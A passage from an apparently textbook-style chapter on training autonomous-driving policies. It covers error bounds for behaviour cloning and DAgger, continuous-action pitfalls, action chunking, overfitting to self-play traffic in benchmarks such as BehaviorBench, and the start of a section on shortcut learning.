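The bound grows quadratically because the first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps, with probability at most about $\varepsilon$ at each, and may spoil up to $T$ steps. If a policy makes one mistake in 10,000 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 1 over 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten decisions per second. Over a drive ten times as long, it allows an extra cost of 100. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems show this quadratic growth,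 so no better proof could remove it in general.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples. The expert drives first, and the program trains a policy on the recordings. Then the policy drives while the expert states what it would have done in each situation. The program adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. In early rounds the expert can also take some of the actions, because the first policies may drive into situations that a better one would never reach.

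For a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations that it gets into itself, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the largest extra cost of a single wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can undo any mistake at a total cost of 3, the extra cost over 1,000 steps is at most 0.3, compared with a bound of 100 for cloning at the same error rate. An expert can easily correct a slight drift within the lane, but when a mistake can't be undone, such as driving off a bridge, $u$ can be as large as $T$, making the bound quadratic again. The error rate may also be higher than in cloning, since the policy has to match the expert in more varied situations. Ross and colleagues report that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart.

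Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests if training minimises a suitable loss. They analysed the logarithmic loss, which is $-\log p$ when the policy gives the expert's action probability $p$. The sum of this loss over all steps is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole run, so training favours policies that would reproduce entire runs, whereas the older analysis counts mistakes step by step.

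For a deterministic expert and $n$ recorded runs, the expected shortfall in total reward is at most of the order of

$$\frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the range of the total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The length of the run does not appear. The analysis limits the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in the run, and one departure can cost at most $R$. With a million candidates and 1,000 runs, $\log(10^6)/1000$ is about 1.4%, whether the runs last 100 steps or 1,000.

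If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows linearly. This still matches what DAgger achieves in favourable cases, but requires no queries to the expert. The result requires the candidate policies to include the expert and to use the same parameters at every step. If the expert sometimes acts at random and rewards accrue at every step, quadratic growth can still be unavoidable. Foster and colleagues found that longer runs did not increase the shortfall in the Atari game Beam Rider or the simulated walking robot Walker2d, after scaling the rewards to be comparable.

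### When small steering errors grow

The guarantee for discrete choices depends on the policy matching the expert exactly most of the time. A policy can do this when choosing between three lanes, but it will almost never match a steering angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates the problem with a smooth curve between 0 and 1. From $n$ exact points, a program can learn every such curve to within about $1/n$. Yet in the worst case it has zero chance of predicting a new point exactly, which is the measure the earlier proofs rely on.

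What matters, then, is whether later steps enlarge or reduce a small error. Two simple rules for the error $e_t$ at step $t$ show how much depends on this:

$$e_{t+1} = 1.1\,e_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad e_{t+1} = 0.9\,e_t + 1\ \text{cm}$$

Under the first rule, an error of 1 cm grows by 10% at each step. After 100 steps, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second, it is about 138 metres, even though the policy has made no further mistake. Under the second, the error shrinks by 10% at each step, but the policy also adds 1 cm of new error. Starting from 1 cm, the error approaches 10 cm over the same period and never exceeds it.

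An expert who steers back towards the middle of the lane produces the second kind of behaviour, but Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a close copy of the expert may not. They assume that the expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that actions change gradually with the state. The dynamics (the rules by which actions change the state) are also deterministic and smooth. They are stable both with the expert in control and with no control input, so the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially. The learner has $n$ recorded runs but does not know the dynamics.

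The researchers construct a family of such problems in which a program can reduce the error on the expert's data to the order of some small $\varepsilon_n$. For any learning method that returns a policy of the type described below, at least one problem in the family gives an expected extra cost of at least

$$C \min\bigl\{\,1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\,\bigr\}$$

The constant $C$ does not depend on the length of the run. $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how sharply curved the policy may be. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 131 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200, but the second term caps the bound. The value 1.05 comes from the construction and is not an estimate for cars.

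The theorem covers smooth policies that choose an action from the current state alone and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. A smooth network that outputs a single steering angle qualifies, with or without added noise of a fixed spread. The training method doesn't matter as long as it uses only the recorded runs, so the result applies to offline reinforcement learning as well as cloning, even with access to the reward.

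The proof uses two worlds, A and B, that produce identical recordings. The state has two main coordinates, and the recordings contain no information about how the expert would correct a displacement in the first. A small copying error elsewhere causes such a displacement, and the policy has to respond without an example. Suppose it responds to a displacement $x$ with $ax$. In one version of the construction, each step then multiplies the displacement by $1.4 + a$ in world A and by $a - 0.9$ in world B.

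The expert uses $a = -1.4$ in world A and $a = 0.9$ in world B, which removes the displacement in one step. Either value, used in the other world, makes the displacement 2.3 times as large at every step. The best compromise, $a = -0.25$, still makes it grow by 15% per step in both worlds. Nothing in the recordings shows which world is real, so no fixed value of $a$ is safe.

Both worlds are stable without control, so doing nothing would be safe. In world A, this stability comes from the second coordinate, which pushes back against the first. The expert's recorded actions cancel that push, and so does a policy that copies them. A policy that leaves the push in place avoids the growth but makes large errors on the recorded runs.

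This makes the theorem stronger than the first error rule, which assumed growth of 10%. Here every disturbance dies away both under the expert and without any control, and growth arises only when the imperfect copy takes over. If the dynamics may be unstable without control, the corresponding factor is $2^T$, and in the worst case no policy trained only on the expert's runs can avoid it, however complex the policy is. This result requires the state to have enough dimensions, but the number required grows only logarithmically with $T$.

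The two theorems rule out a general guarantee that a small error on recorded data leads to small errors on the road. They don't establish that a car behaves like the constructed examples, and Foster and colleagues saw no such growth in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained a cloned policy on their own construction, its error on held-out recordings fell during training while its error in control rose, so an open-loop test would have ranked its later versions best. Random actions performed better than any of the learned policies.

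### Noise in the recordings

One way to avoid the problem is to change the recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain cloning prevents exponential growth in error if the expert's runs are spread out enough around the usual path. The learner can then learn how the expert responds to a displacement in every direction that matters.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the expert's commands before the vehicle carries them out, but record the commands the expert intended. They leave some runs free of noise, because a policy trained only on disturbed runs may learn too little about the normal path.

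With half the runs disturbed, the policy's squared error in control is provably at most proportional to $T$ times its squared error on the recordings, provided the noise is not too strong. The dynamics may be unstable without control, but the expert must be able to stabilise them, and the expert, the learned policy and the dynamics must all be smooth. The method does not need the expert after the first round of recordings. In the simulated running task HalfCheetah, it did about as well as DAgger. It did very badly when the disturbed commands were stored as if the expert had intended them.

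These experiments used simulated robots, so they do not show how much noise a driving policy would need. Researchers can safely push the expert's car sideways in a traffic simulator, although the noise must be small enough for the expert to recover without hitting anyone. A dataset of ordinary human driving contains only the small wobbles that drivers happened to make, and nobody can add disturbances afterwards to find out how the drivers would have responded. Smoothness is also a questionable assumption in traffic, because a driver's decision to stop or go at an amber light can change abruptly within a metre.

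### Carrying out several actions at once

Action chunking changes the policy but not the recordings. The network predicts a sequence of actions from one observation, and the vehicle carries out several of them before the network receives another. If the learned corrections are what makes errors grow, applying them less often can improve control, even though the vehicle temporarily doesn't respond to what is happening.

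To see roughly why, suppose the vehicle reduces any displacement by 10% per step, but each faulty correction doubles it. With a correction at every step, the displacement grows by a factor of $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$ per step. With one correction every eight steps, it changes by a factor of $2 \times 0.9^8 \approx 0.86$ over the whole chunk, so it shrinks. Seven steps is the shortest chunk for which the displacement shrinks. If each correction multiplied the displacement by four, the chunk would need 14 steps, so the required length grows only with the logarithm of this multiplier.

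Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the dynamics are stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough, the squared error in control is at most a constant times the squared error on the recordings, however long the run is. The result also requires the policy to be stable in some model of the dynamics, which need not be accurate. Ordinary training does not ensure this stability, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how best to enforce it.

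Their experiments are consistent with the stability condition. In a simulated tool-hanging task with a robot arm, executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate. Predicting long sequences but executing only the first action helped much less. The arm had a separate controller that moved it towards each commanded position, which made the system stable. Chunking severely reduced performance in HalfCheetah, which has no such controller.

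A car with a fixed steering angle does not return to its lane by itself. At 15 m/s, a heading error of 1° moves it 26 cm sideways every second. A chunk of raw steering commands therefore does not meet the theorem's condition. If the policy predicts points on a path and a separate controller steers towards them, the system is more like the robot arm, but the guarantee would still have to be established for that car and controller.

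Chunking delays a driving policy's reactions. At 15 m/s, a car travels 12 metres during a chunk of eight 0.1-second actions, and the policy cannot respond to a pedestrian who steps out in that time. Zhang and colleagues tested no driving task, so their results do not show whether the gain in stability would outweigh the delay.

### Returning to a list of actions

Designers can also make the controls discrete again, as Distelzweig and colleagues did. Other programs, such as the traffic model SMART, choose from a vocabulary of tokens that each stand for a short piece of movement. Both approaches make exact matches with the expert possible. If the expert chooses from the same options and the other conditions hold, the result of Foster and colleagues applies, even though the car's position remains continuous.

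Human drivers can steer at any angle, so a program that uses a fixed list of actions has to round theirs. Suppose the list has 13 steering angles spaced 5° apart, from −30° to 30°. Rounding can then be wrong by up to 2.5°. If a car with 2.7 metres between its axles holds that error for one second at 10 m/s, it ends up about 0.8 metres to the side of its intended position. Simchowitz and colleagues note that such rounding errors can grow exponentially, so using discrete actions does not remove the worst case.

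A finer list of actions reduces the rounding error but leaves fewer examples of each action. Longer tokens reduce the number of decisions but introduce the same delay as action chunking. Unlike a cloned policy, one trained by reinforcement learning is trained on the effects of its own coarse controls, so it can learn to compensate at the next step. Unless the reward discourages it, the policy may do this by switching back and forth between neighbouring steering angles, which is uncomfortable for passengers.

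### Correction by a teacher in a traffic simulator

Of these remedies, DAgger has the most direct evidence from driving. Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026), in *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*, used it to transfer driving skill from discrete-action policies to continuous-action ones. They trained two teachers in PufferDrive by self-play, a small network and a larger one, each with 63 actions. The students kept most of the teacher's network but produced continuous values for acceleration and steering speed. At first the teacher drove all the vehicles. The students then gradually took over more of them, while the teacher still supplied the correct action at every step.

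One type of student outputs the controls directly. Another uses model predictive control, which plans one second ahead with equations for the car's motion, applies the first action and then plans again. The planner's constraints keep the car between the road edges and away from the four nearest vehicles, but it can violate them at a penalty because some situations leave no permitted action. The researchers trained nine copies of each student and tested them on maps and scenes from three sources. Neither teachers nor students had trained on the Waymo scenes. The table gives the sum of the collision rate and the off-road rate per vehicle.

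| Policy | CARLA | nuPlan | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher, discrete actions | 0.245 | 0.181 | 0.298 |
| Small student, direct continuous control | 0.226 | 0.205 | 0.299 |
| Small student, planner with constraints | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.261 |
| Large teacher, discrete actions | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| Large student, direct continuous control | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Large student, planner with constraints | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.046 |

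The large student with direct control performed almost exactly like its teacher on all three test sets, so changing to continuous controls reduced its performance very little. The small student did worse than its teacher on nuPlan. Adding constraints helped the weaker policy on CARLA and both policies on the unfamiliar Waymo scenes, where most of the gain came from staying on the road. But the planner takes the road edges from exact map data, so a car with imperfect sensors might benefit less.

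All the students trained with DAgger, so these results do not show how much worse plain cloning would have been. They also do not test the exponential bound, which concerns learners that have only the expert's recordings, because these students drove in the simulator and received corrections for their own mistakes.

The corrections were easy to collect because the teacher was a program. The students needed between 10 and 60 million of them to reach their best results. Training the large constrained student took two to just over three hours on one graphics card, compared with 11.4 hours for its teacher. At ten decisions per second, that many corrections would cover roughly 280 to 1,670 hours of driving, and a human expert would have to spend that time specifying the right controls for a car that someone else is driving.

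## When other road users react

A teacher can correct a policy's steering without considering the other drivers. Pulling out at a junction is harder to judge because the outcome also depends on what another driver does. On the toy road, the other car moved the same way whatever the ego vehicle did, so a policy could ignore the effect of its own actions on that car.

If the other driver chooses an action $b$, the next state depends on both actions, and the transition function becomes $T(s,a,b,s')$. As long as that driver follows a fixed policy $\pi_o$, the ego vehicle still faces an ordinary MDP:

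$$T_o(s,a,s') = \sum_b \pi_o(b|s)\,T(s,a,b,s')$$

The other driver's habits are now part of the transition function. A different driver on the same road creates a different MDP, which may have a different best policy.

Suppose the ego vehicle and another car approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends, and each can go or wait. The ego vehicle's penalty is 0 if it passes first, 1 if it waits while the other car passes, 2 if both wait and 10 if both go. If the other driver waits with probability $q$, the average penalty is $10(1-q)$ for going and $1+q$ for waiting, so going is better only if $q$ is above 9/11, or about 82%. A policy trained among drivers who wait 95% of the time learns to go, with an average penalty of 0.5. Among drivers who wait half the time, the same policy has an average penalty of 5, although waiting would reduce it to 1.5.

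Self-play can also produce policies that fail when they meet each other, and training can't reveal this because each policy drives only with its own copies. One policy may learn that the northbound car goes first, and another that the southbound car does. Among its own copies, each policy waits half the time and never crashes, so its average penalty is 0.5. When the two policies meet, they either both go or both wait, and the average penalty is 6.

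### What each kind of traffic teaches

Under log replay, other cars never make room for the ego vehicle, but a policy can rely on them to slow down wherever they did for the original driver. Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) still used replay in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* because a realistic test needs surrounding cars that react as people would, and no policies for driving such cars were available. They expected replay to make driving harder, since the other cars do nothing to avoid a collision.

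IDM cars make room for a vehicle that moves into their lane. If both cars are travelling at 10 m/s and the ego vehicle cuts in 10 metres ahead, an IDM car with the parameters given earlier brakes mildly, at about 1.8 m/s². If the gap is 5 metres, it brakes at 9.4 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake on dry asphalt. IDM cars respond without delay and have no upper limit on braking unless the simulator adds one, so a policy can learn that cutting in is safe. At a crossing, an IDM car may not slow down at all, since it reacts only to the car ahead.

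In self-play, a policy can rely on the other cars making the decisions it would make itself. Their driving improves from almost random to skilled during training, so the policy meets a range of behaviour, but by the end it has adapted to one kind of driver.

Models learned from human data, such as SMART, react more realistically. SMART learned by behaviour cloning. In the version used for BehaviorBench, each token covers half a second of movement, so a car travelling at 10 m/s moves 5 metres before the model selects its next token. Like any cloned policy, SMART is also least reliable in situations that are rare in its recordings, and a policy trained in this traffic could learn to exploit its errors.

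Vehicles driven by learned traffic models also collide. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, let a fine-tuned version of SMART drive every vehicle and found a collision rate of 6.1%. Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026), in *AutoWorld*, added predictions from laser-scanner data to a traffic model. On nuPlan, they report a collision figure of 8.1 for their model and between 23.8 and 36.9 for six earlier ones.

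### Eight kinds of traffic in BehaviorBench

Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench to measure how much a planner's results depend on the surrounding traffic. It uses two sets of 1,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The researchers drew one set at random. For the other, the interactive set, they chose the scenes with the highest values of

$$S_{\text{int}} = \lambda \sum_i w_i \min(c_i/\tau_i,\,1)$$

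Each $c_i$ measures one source of difficulty in the recording, and its contribution stops growing at a threshold $\tau_i$. The number of road users whose paths cross the ego vehicle's has the largest weight (0.30), followed by the time spent less than three seconds from a collision (0.20). Changes in acceleration and changes in steering near other vehicles have weights of 0.15 each, and the number of road users nearby and the distance to the goal have weights of 0.10 each. The factor $\lambda$ is 1 if reaching the goal requires a turn or lane change and 0.5 otherwise.

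The benchmark runs each planner in eight kinds of traffic. The first four use IDM, log replay, SMART and copies of a policy trained by self-play with PPO, respectively. The next three use a single network that can drive aggressively, normally or cautiously, and the last mixes these three styles. Pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded movements.

The score for each scene is

$$(1-\text{collision})\,(1-\text{off-road})\times\text{goal}\times(0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{alignment}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{centre}})$$

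The first three terms are 0 or 1, so an at-fault collision, leaving the road or missing the goal reduces the score to zero. Comfort falls with hard acceleration, hard cornering and jerk (rapid changes in acceleration). Alignment is the share of time the car points within 15° of the lane's direction. The centre score falls from 1 to 0 as the average distance from the middle of the lane grows to 2 metres.

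Distelzweig and colleagues tested five planners: PPO, IDM, PDM, SMART and a combination of PDM and PPO. The PPO planner is the self-play policy that also drives the PPO traffic. Its training rewarded only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. IDM follows its lane. PDM, a rule-based planner that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, compares 15 versions of lane following with different target speeds and cannot change lanes. The table gives average scores out of 100.

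| Set and planner | PPO traffic | IDM | SMART | Log replay | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive: IDM | 20.5 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 12.4 | 16.4 |
| Interactive: PDM | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 20.6 | 34.0 | 29.6 | 16.5 | 24.6 |
| Interactive: PPO | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 38.8 | 58.4 | 54.1 | 44.3 | 51.5 |
| Interactive: SMART | 33.3 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 37.7 | 34.9 | 33.2 | 21.5 | 29.5 |
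| Interactive: PDM+PPO | 59.4 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 41.7 | 64.0 | 61.1 | 47.6 | 56.7 |
| Random: IDM | 58.9 | 55.2 | 52.8 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 55.2 | 53.6 | 55.6 |
| Random: PDM | 66.8 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 56.7 | 66.0 | 62.4 | 57.7 | 61.1 |
| Random: PPO | 64.0 | 58.8 | 56.5 | 53.1 | 63.0 | 60.5 | 56.8 | 59.9 |
| Random: SMART | 48.0 | 47.7 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 47.5 | 47.1 | 42.8 | 45.6 |
| Random: PDM+PPO | 71.2 | 65.8 | 64.4 | 61.3 | 72.0 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 68.5 |

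Excluding the combined planner, PPO scores highest on the interactive set and PDM scores highest on the random set in every kind of traffic. The selection of scenes explains part of this reversal, because the factor $\lambda$ favours scenes that need a turn or lane change, and PDM cannot change lanes.

The planners also lose points for different reasons. Driving among copies of itself on the interactive set, the PPO planner reached the goal in 96.9% of scenes but earned about 61% of the available points for driving style. In the same traffic, the IDM planner reached the goal in 21% of scenes and earned about 96% of the style points.

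### Evidence for overfitting to training opponents

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that policies trained by self-play overfit to their training opponents. In the interactive scenes, the PPO planner's score falls 22%, from 59.5 among its own copies to 46.7 in IDM traffic. But the scores of two rule-based planners, IDM and PDM, also fall, by 27% and 17%. These planners never had training opponents, so their losses must come from IDM traffic being harder, and PPO's loss could have the same cause.

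BehaviorBench removes cars once they reach their goals, which is one likely source of difficulty. Cars trained to reach their goals may clear the road sooner than IDM cars do. The results for the three driving styles fit this explanation, since PDM scores 34.0 among aggressive cars and 16.5 among cautious ones, which often block PDM's way.

At-fault collisions are better evidence. The next table gives the percentage of interactive scenes that ended in one.

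| Planner | PPO traffic | IDM | SMART | Log replay | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| PDM | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| PPO | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| SMART | 3.5 | 14.3 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 15.3 | 11.1 |
| PDM+PPO | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 14.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

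The PPO planner caused 5 collisions in 1,000 scenes among its own copies and 40 in IDM traffic, a difference far too large to be chance. Distelzweig and colleagues also tested versions saved at different points in training, up to $10^{11}$ agent steps. The collision rate among copies stayed near zero at every stage, while the rate in IDM traffic was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane keeping, widened the gap.

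Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of overfitting. SMART trained with neither PPO nor IDM cars, yet its collision rate rose from 3.5% to 14.3%, so IDM cars are probably easier to hit. PPO's rate rose eightfold and SMART's fourfold, so familiarity may still have an effect, but a smaller one than PPO's figures alone suggest. PDM's low rates are also hard to compare with PPO's, because PDM reached its goal in only about a quarter of these scenes in IDM traffic, and a car that mostly waits has few chances to hit anyone.

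The PPO planner did well among aggressive cars it had not trained with. It had 9 at-fault collisions in 1,000 scenes, not significantly more than the 5 it had among copies of itself. But the aggressive cars came from the same kind of self-play, so unfamiliar traffic seems to matter mainly when it behaves differently from the traffic in training.

A cleaner test would train the same kind of policy in two kinds of traffic and evaluate each policy in both. Cornelisse and colleagues came close to this. Their policies trained against log replay caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of held-out replay scenes, compared with 2.1% for a policy trained by ordinary self-play. When the replay-trained policies drove all the vehicles, the rate rose to 0.8–1.2%. These results support the claim that policies adapt to their training traffic and show that the problem is not specific to self-play.

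The rule for assigning fault also misses some failures to give way. The ego vehicle is at fault if it hits a car ahead or a stationary car, but a side collision counts as its fault only if it was changing lanes. A collision is therefore not counted as its fault if it pulls out at a junction and a crossing car hits its side. The scene still scores zero because the run ends before the goal. When the traffic changed from PPO to IDM, the PPO planner reached the goal 16.7 percentage points less often, while its at-fault collisions rose by only 3.5 points. The published figures do not show how much of the remaining drop came from collisions that were not counted as the planner's fault.

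### Established benchmarks and realism

Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a PPO planner by self-play on nuPlan's maps and tested it on two established benchmarks with reactive traffic. Val14 contains 1,118 mostly routine nuPlan scenes, and interPlan adds 80 hand-designed scenes that require more interaction. DiffusionPlanner is a planner trained by imitation.

| Planner | Val14 | interPlan |
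|---|---|---|
| PDM | 92.1 | 41.7 |
| PPO | 67.2 | 42.1 |
| PDM+PPO | 92.5 | 43.2 |
| DiffusionPlanner | 82.8 | 25.8 |

PPO's low score on Val14 is weak evidence of how it reacts to other drivers. It scored 39 for comfort and 63 for keeping a safe time to collision, compared with PDM's 95 and 94, but its training reward included neither measure. PPO was closer to PDM on avoiding at-fault collisions, with 91.5 compared with 97.9. On interPlan, the two are practically equal, because the 0.4-point difference between them is smaller than the 1.25 points that one of the 80 scenes can be worth.

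If the PPO planner fails in unfamiliar traffic, it matters whether that traffic is more or less like human driving than the traffic it trained with. The researchers measured this with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which runs each scene 32 times with one model driving all the vehicles and estimates how probable the recorded speeds, distances and road positions are given the simulated ones. On the interactive set, replaying the recordings scores 0.80 and random actions score 0.41. SMART scores 0.74, IDM 0.67 and PPO 0.64. The aggressive, normal and cautious styles score between 0.65 and 0.68.

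PPO cars are thus the least human-like of the learned traffic, so a low collision rate among them is weak evidence of safety around people. A high realism score does not guarantee safe behaviour either. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings in which sensor noise made two cars appear to collide. In these cases, the realism metric gives a lower score to simulated cars that avoid the collision.

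BehaviorBench has no traffic lights or stop signs. Removing cars when they reach their goals prevents some of the resulting blockages, but it also leaves fewer cars on the road during a test of interaction. The planners receive every object's exact position, so the benchmark does not test whether they can handle a driver hidden behind a van.

### Checking the policy's choices

The combined planner, PDM+PPO, uses the self-play PPO policy only as a fallback. PDM first scores its 15 lane-following options, predicting that every other car will keep its current speed for four seconds. If all of them score zero, the planner simulates that policy's eight most likely actions for one second each and picks the best.

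In the interactive scenes with IDM traffic, the combined planner reduced at-fault collisions from 4.0% to 0.5%. It reached the goal in 66.7% of scenes, compared with 80.2% for PPO alone, so some of the safety came from caution. Its overall score was higher, but the gain is less impressive because the planner chooses between PPO's actions using the benchmark's own scoring formula. Under log replay, it still caused a collision in 14.6% of scenes.

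The interactive results gradually worsened as the simulated period grew beyond about one second. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to predictions in which other cars do not respond to the ego vehicle. A car that would have made room appears to block the way, and the planner becomes too cautious.

### Varying what other drivers want

Another remedy is to make the copies in self-play behave differently. GIGAFLOW, a large self-play system from 2025, does this by varying the reward. At the start of each episode, every vehicle draws ten values at random, including the penalties for collision and discomfort and the speed it may have at the goal. The network receives these values as inputs, so it learns many driving styles and trains among cars that use all of them. Distelzweig and colleagues used the same method to produce their three driving styles.

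After training, the designer selects a driving style by fixing values such as the collision weight and the maximum speed at the goal. The aggressive style has a collision weight of 0.2 and a maximum speed of 30 m/s, while the cautious style has a weight of 3 and a maximum of 5 m/s. A policy trained in this mixture cannot rely on every other driver acting as it would.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested the three driving styles as planners in IDM traffic, which was not used in their training. The aggressive style collided most often, and the cautious one slightly more often than the normal one, perhaps because hesitating in dense traffic causes collisions. These results show that the inputs control the driving style, but testing whether varied rewards reduce overfitting would require a comparison with the ordinary PPO planner.

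The researchers credit GIGAFLOW with narrowing the gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic, but its training covered 1.6 billion kilometres over ten days. Designers must also choose the range of each reward value. If no driver in training behaves like an IDM car at a crossing, varying the rewards gives the policy no direct practice with such a driver.

### Anchoring self-play to human driving

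Recordings of human driving can help determine which convention the copies adopt. In the narrow-road example, the reward is the same whether northbound or southbound cars go first. If people usually let the northbound car go first, even a small penalty for departing from human habits could lead the copies to do the same.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied this idea to driving in 2024 with Human-Regularized PPO. It trains a policy by self-play and penalises it when its action probabilities differ from those of a policy cloned from human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues report that the simulator ran at only 2,000 steps per second and that training covered 140 million steps in 200 scenes over five days. The resulting policies drove more like humans and coordinated better with replayed human traffic, which they had not met in self-play.

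SPACeR, the method of Chang and colleagues, uses a much stronger model of human driving, a fine-tuned SMART model with 3.2 million parameters. This reference model receives the whole scene, while the policy receives only its own surroundings. At each step, the policy earns a reward for choosing an action that the reference model considers likely:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)$$

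A second term penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the reference model's. Both choose from the same 200 short movements so that their probabilities can be compared. In the researchers' tests, the KL penalty accounted for most of the improvement. Adding it to the ordinary task reward raised the realism score from 0.70 to 0.73. The likelihood reward alone made the driving less varied and left the score at 0.69.

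SPACeR's final policy scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for ordinary PPO and 0.716 for the researchers' own version of Human-Regularized PPO. The reference model scored higher, at 0.766, but SPACeR's policy has only about 65,000 parameters and simulates traffic nearly ten times as fast. BehaviorBench uses different scenes and a different simulator, so its scores are not directly comparable with these.

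Chang and colleagues used SPACeR's policy as traffic for almost 40 other planners, but did not test it as a driver in traffic it had not trained with. The planners' scores under log replay correlated less with their scores in this traffic than with their scores in the reference model's traffic. The researchers interpret the lower correlation as a sign of more realistic reactions, but it could also come from reactions that are different without being more realistic. The comparison included no human drivers, so it does not show which explanation is right.

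Cornelisse and colleagues returned to the simpler approach of 2024 with far more self-play. They cloned a policy $\tau$ from a small amount of human driving and then trained a new policy $\pi$ for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. The training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + 0.075\;\mathbb{E}_o\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}(\tau(\cdot|o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|o))\bigr]$$

The penalty is large when the new policy gives little probability to an action the cloned policy would often choose. It applies in the situations the new policy reaches, including ones missing from the human driving data. The cloned policy drives poorly. Trained on 30 minutes of data, it completed only 37% of replay scenes without colliding or leaving the road. The cloned policy influences the new policy's habits, while the reward for reaching the goal safely still corrects the cloned policy's mistakes.

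On 10,000 held-out scenes with log replay, training with 30 minutes of human driving data reduced the at-fault collision rate from 2.1% to 0.7%. SMART trained on 52 days of human data had a rate of 1.6%. However, the share of runs that left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, and the overall success rate hardly changed, at 96.7% without human data and 96.8% with it. The policy also took longer to finish a scene, averaging 64 steps compared with 38 for ordinary self-play, and its realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725.

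The researchers then chose the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, ran each ten times and added IDM traffic. None of these policies had trained with replayed or IDM cars. A run counts as successful if the car reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving used | Log replay: at-fault collisions | IDM: at-fault collisions | Log replay: successful runs | IDM: successful runs |
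|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% | 92.3% | 88.3% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% | 94.9% | 90.8% |

The gain under log replay is clear, but this is the traffic most likely to favour the method, because the cloned policy learned from recordings in the same dataset. The evidence is weaker in IDM traffic, which is a more independent test. The collision rates there have standard errors of about 0.4 percentage points, and the rate with three hours of data is almost as high as with none. The success rate barely changes until the researchers use 30 hours.

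The number of scenes used for self-play had a much larger effect. Without human data, a policy trained on 10 scenes caused a collision in 42.8% of the interactive runs with IDM traffic, while one trained on 50,000 scenes did so in 3.8%. Both policies trained only with copies of themselves, so poor results in unfamiliar traffic can also come from training on too few scenes.

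## When the roads and situations are new

A policy can do well in its training scenes by relying on details that have nothing to do with driving. Suppose it learns to pass roadworks in 1,000 scenes, each with a barrier blocking the ego vehicle's lane and a row of cones behind the barrier. It could learn either of two rules: change lane if something blocks the lane, or change lane if there are cones nearby. Both give the right action every time, so nothing in these scenes favours one over the other. At a new site with a barrier but no cones, a policy that learned the second rule would drive into the barrier. If the lane were free and the cones were on the pavement, it would change lane unnecessarily.

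Variety in the training scenes helps when it separates a cue, such as the cones, from the reason for the action. Another 10,000 scenes of the same kind would not help, because the two rules agree in all of them. But if the cones stand beside a free lane in 5% of the scenes, the second rule is wrong in those scenes, and training starts to correct it.

Distribution shift is a difference between training and test situations, and the generalisation gap is the resulting loss in performance. The toy road had no such gap because training could cover every state.

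### Shortcuts, causal confusion and copycats

Changing lanes because of the cones is an example of shortcut learning. The policy relies on a cue that appears alongside the right action in training but is not the reason that action is right.

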